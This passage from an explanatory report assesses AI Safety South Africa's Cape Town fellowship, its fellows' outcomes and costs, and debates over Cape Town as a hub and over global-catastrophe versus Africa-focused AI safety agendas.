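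The fellows built on their mentors' existing work, which makes it harder to judge what the programme itself added. Kundu shared first authorship with Tewolde, and Conitzer had already written about cooperation between similar agents. Ebead used Concordia, a simulation tool Leibo had helped to develop. Working on an experienced researcher's existing questions is a sensible way to learn, and it probably helped the fellows publish quickly. It also means some of this research might have happened without a fellowship in Cape Town, perhaps with different junior authors.

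Less is known about the fellows' careers. In July 2026 Low and Duys described themselves as co-founders of Habermolt and senior software engineers at the petition website Change.org. It is unclear whether they got the Change.org jobs before or after the fellowship. No account was found of most other fellows' later jobs.

No second Cooperative AI Research Fellowship has been announced. PIBBSS is instead running its own three-month fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, for researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy. AISSA is providing local support, which suggests that at least one partner wanted to work with it in the city again.

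### How many of the fellows were African?

The 10 fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. If the Cooperative AI Foundation counted each fellow under one country, between two and four were African. AISSA has not published how many Africans applied, so it is impossible to tell whether they were more or less likely than others to get a place.

The organisers planned for a global cohort, wanting both to give Africans a way into the field and to offer a base to foreign researchers who have trouble getting visas elsewhere. They also hoped to shape an African research agenda, but the three main projects did less towards that goal, since none is specifically about Africa. At the Stellenbosch workshop, the research on adapting AI models to African settings came from Gray Manicom of the Policy Innovation Lab, not from a fellow.

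People already in South Africa still benefited, though the list of countries doesn't show it. Ebead came to the country for a master's degree at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences and later published with a Google DeepMind researcher. Formanek, the fellowship's research manager, co-authored both Ebead's paper and the one on Habermolt.

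## What lessons were reported, and is Cape Town a good place for this work?

Cape Town has proved a practical place to run an AI safety fellowship. It is less clearly a good base for bringing people from elsewhere in Africa into the field, and at least one person who knows the city well has argued that it is the wrong place for that.

### What AISSA and its partners learned

Hyams's main lesson from the fellowship was that distance need not be an obstacle. He told the Cooperative AI Foundation that the fellowship had proved "we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". Before the fellowship, the organisers had considered the city's remoteness a risk, but they argued in their appeal on Manifund that they had reduced this risk by securing mentors, venues and support staff early and by having experienced advisers.

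Cape Town's remoteness probably affected mentoring more than anything else. Some mentors worked in Toronto, Seattle and Singapore, in time zones six to ten hours from Cape Town's. But mentors in London or Germany were only an hour or two away, and a fellowship in San Francisco would have had a similar problem with different mentors.

There is no known fuller account of what AISSA itself would do differently, so most of the specific lessons come from its partners. Before the 2024 camp, the Condor Initiative listed on Manifund several ways the camp could fail. Students might find the ideas too strange, so it planned to present them scientifically and encourage criticism. The Brazilian format might not suit South Africa, so it planned to involve local advisers and organisers. In the end the local group had to help run the camp and support the students afterwards, so the plan depended on a partner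 having time for both.

Organisers' time also ran short elsewhere. In mid-2026 Apart Research held a weekend hackathon with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Gelves, who organised the one in Colombia, concluded in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) that neither talent nor money had been the limit, since the hub drew 179 applicants and cost only about $104 per participant. But Gelves had a full-time job and could not keep the participants working together afterwards. AISSA has paid staff, which should make follow-up easier, though they also have other commitments.

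### The organisers' case for Cape Town

The fellowship's organisers argued that Cape Town would cost less than British or American hubs and offer a high quality of life. The saving is probably moderate. Accommodation, meals, office space, the retreat and research managers' salaries depend most on local prices, and together they make up 28% of the cost per fellow, or $5,740. If they all cost twice as much in London, a fellow there would cost about $26,000 instead of $20,500. Flights to Cape Town would offset some of the saving for fellows from Europe or North America.

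The stipend is the largest cost, and it doesn't automatically fall when a programme moves somewhere cheaper. PIBBSS offers the same $3,000 a month for its own fellowship in Cape Town. The money goes further there, which makes the offer more attractive to fellows but doesn't save the funder anything.

Another argument for Cape Town is that it gives researchers an alternative to Britain and the United States, which could matter a great deal to someone whose Indian or Sudanese passport makes entry there difficult. But South Africa has entry rules too. The Condor Initiative's spending on the camp included visa agents, and PIBBSS offers its fellows letters to support their visa applications. The organisers haven't published how many fellows had trouble getting visas elsewhere, so we don't know how large this advantage is.

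The organisers also pointed to demand for researchers at local universities. The Policy Innovation Lab's workshop with AISSA shows that academics there are interested, but their interest may not lead to permanent jobs.

Finally, the fellowship was supposed to give talented Africans a way into the field. Its African applicants included DeepMind scholars and people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These credentials are good evidence of ability, but they weaken the claim that the applicants needed the fellowship, because someone with a NeurIPS paper is more likely than most to get an offer abroad. The fellowship may have made more difference to capable people without such credentials, if it selected any.

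PIBBSS's decision to hold a fellowship in Cape Town is better evidence that the city suits this work than any of these arguments. PIBBSS held its previous fellowship in London, then planned for about 20 researchers in Cape Town, twice as many as AISSA hosted. Its announcement doesn't explain the choice of city.

### Is Cape Town too unlike the rest of Africa?

People in the effective altruism movement had already debated Cape Town's merits. Before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a group proposed opening a shared office there. They wanted to rent space for about 25 people for six months, and imagined an office for 75 to 100 by 2035. The office would serve Africans working on the movement's causes and visitors escaping the northern winter. The group mentioned the city's universities, technology companies, low living costs, beaches and weather.

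One Cape Town resident liked the idea but thought it had two conflicting goals, giving foreigners a pleasant place to work and creating a base for reaching Africans. The resident recommended Lagos, Nairobi or even Johannesburg for reaching Africans, because Cape Town feels more European than most African cities.

The resident had helped run a pan-African startup incubator in Cape Town. The team later decided the location had been good for their own lives but bad for their mission. Startups from Cape Town tended to expand to Britain or the United States, while those that spread across Africa more often began in Nigeria. People from other African countries were keen to visit if someone paid, but some Nigerians had experienced xenophobia.

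Others disagreed. One objected to the idea that a place must be harsh to count as African. Another praised Lagos but warned that power cuts there could last 20 hours a day, making an office expensive to run. These replies show that Cape Town has practical advantages, but they don't address the point about where its people and companies look for opportunities.

AISSA's record gives that point some support. Two of the successes Hyams mentions are a job at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellowship, both with organisations based outside Africa. Only two of the eight countries represented in the 2026 fellowship were African. But AISSA doesn't claim to serve the whole continent. Its donation page lists its region as Southern Africa, for which Cape Town is a more reasonable base. The objection applies mainly to AISSA's larger ambition of shaping an African research agenda.

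The 2026 hackathon offers a rough comparison of talent. Cape Town produced 14 of the 216 projects and Johannesburg nine. Two of these 23 projects placed in the top tenth and five in the top fifth, about as many as if the two cities had done exactly as well as everyone else. They supplied most of the 32 projects from Africa's five hubs, but Lagos and Nairobi had no hub, and the competition's African winner came from outside the five hub cities. Organisers who recruit only where a community already exists will miss people like this winner.

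### Why the office never opened

The office failed because its main organiser didn't have time for a project that would have needed several staff, and because a fellowship in Mexico was recruiting the same kind of people at the same time, with a stronger team and a more established regional community.

The organiser later had further doubts because money had become scarcer after FTX collapsed and it was unclear whether similar residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been worth their cost. These doubts were not about whether Cape Town itself was suitable. AISSA's fellowship avoided the main problem by having staff and partners, and it gave visitors a specific research project instead of only a desk.

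### Starting where no field exists

In 2023 a Brazilian organiser who had worked on Condor Camp gave advice on building the AI safety field in low- and middle-income countries where hardly anyone works on it. The organiser recommended starting small, by teaching a few colleagues or looking for talent, asking experienced people for criticism early, and approaching policymakers only after building a good record. An amateurish first meeting could put officials off for years, especially when other groups are competing for their attention.

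AISSA broadly followed that order. It held workshops and a pilot course before larger courses and a fellowship, and people from PIBBSS and the Cooperative AI Foundation advised on the fellowship. Its research for UK AISI also gave it a track record in technical work. This doesn't prove the order was necessary, since no similar group in South Africa is known to have tried the reverse.

The Brazilian organiser also warned that training can backfire, because some people who had emigrated for AI safety fellowships ended up making AI systems more capable instead. AISSA hasn't reported whether this has happened to any of its participants, and a count of people who entered "AI" jobs would not show it.

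Money is also a difficulty, because young people in poorer countries may have to support their families and so can't spend years moving between short grants. The campers' increased worry about funding fits this account. A three-month stipend helps someone try research, but they may have no income when it ends.

### How much local demand is there?

Effective Altruism South Africa's first national summit, held in Cape Town in October 2024, attracted 154 applications and 52 participants. Travel costs kept many people away, so attendance understated the interest outside Cape Town. Of the 80 people who received a place without travel support but didn't come, 61 had asked for help with travel. That is about 76%, though the organisers reported 87.5%.

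Most survey respondents were looking for opportunities in their chosen field, and the organisers took this as a sign that the community needed more career support. Respondents rated workshops the most useful part of the programme, ahead of talks and one-to-one meetings. Their average rating for how likely they were to recommend the event was 9.88 out of 10, but the published figures could have come from as few as eight or nine people.

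The summit is only indirect evidence of demand for AI safety. It also covered animal welfare, global health and poverty, and many participants may have come for those. People singled out the AI safety sessions, among others, as good, and one participant valued learning about AI for the first time.

A commenter wanted to know more about what participants were going to do, and whether those who had come through advertisements became seriously involved. The commenter also asked what the summit had cost once the organisers' work was included. The published cost was about $131 per participant, which left out the roughly 700 hours the four organisers had spent on it. Paying them even $10 an hour would have doubled that figure.

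Attendance at AISSA's own events varies widely. Its fellowship showcase drew more than 80 people, but only four went to a *Reading Group & Discussion* session on gradual disempowerment, according to the event page. AISSA seems able to draw a fairly large audience for an interesting evening, but far fewer people for difficult reading.

### Catastrophic risk or harm in Africa now?

AISSA focuses on catastrophes that advanced AI could cause worldwide. Some of its academic neighbours give more weight to harms that AI is causing or could soon cause in Africa, and to Africans' exclusion from decisions about AI.

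*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* argues that national efforts are fragmented and names only five countries with meaningful activity: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. It proposes basing AI governance on human rights, improving public understanding of AI, and holding an annual African Union-level safety forum. It also calls for early warning systems with tests in at least 25 African languages.

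In September 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched a research hub with similar aims, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Shock said the hub would help get Africa's priorities into global debates, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Chinasa Okolo, founder of Technecultura, gave a keynote at the launch. In UCT News' *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025), Okolo argues that mainstream AI safety has been too Western and often ignores how people in the Global South live. Okolo wants tests in more languages, investment in regional infrastructure and public participation in AI governance.

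This emphasis makes sense because a test in English can't show whether a model behaves safely in Hausa, and a developer in California may never notice if it doesn't. African governments also have more power over how their own public services use AI than over what a foreign company builds.

The case for AISSA's emphasis is that a global catastrophe would harm Africans too, even if their governments had handled local problems well, and might be impossible to reverse. Technical researchers don't need their government to have power over foreign companies, because other people can use a good safety test wherever its designer lives. How someone weighs the two approaches depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is and partly on whether they want to influence a government or contribute research.

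The two sets of concerns overlap more than this suggests. An AI safety organiser in Nigeria argues that weak institutions could let AI gradually erode human oversight, for instance through government surveillance and disinformation. That is close to gradual disempowerment, which AISSA's programmes already covered. Britain has also paid for work on both. UK AISI funded AISSA's research on testing models, while AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) lists the British foreign ministry and a Canadian development agency as supporters of the Hub.

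AISSA has responded by addressing African concerns while keeping its main focus. It held the reading group on the African agenda and invited people in Johannesburg to its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* to work on the harms most likely to arise when AI is used in Africa. At its community event in late 2025, Karabo Mokoena spoke about what South Africa should borrow from the European Union's AI law.

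AISSA's public message also varies with the audience. TimesLIVE introduced its work to South Africans with examples such as biased systems and unchecked automation, while Hyams stresses global catastrophe in his profile for donors. The difference may reflect the journalist's choice as much as Hyams's. He has also supported a training initiative called BASE because he thinks AI safety draws people from too narrow a range of backgrounds.

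The closest link between the two approaches is Shock, who helps lead the Hub and whose AI Initiative partnered on the fellowship. The organisers hoped the fellows' research would influence the Hub's work, but no example of this has been found. Habermolt might be a candidate, since Okolo wants more public participation and the website is meant to help people make decisions together. To do that in much of Africa, its agents would have to interview people well in their own languages.
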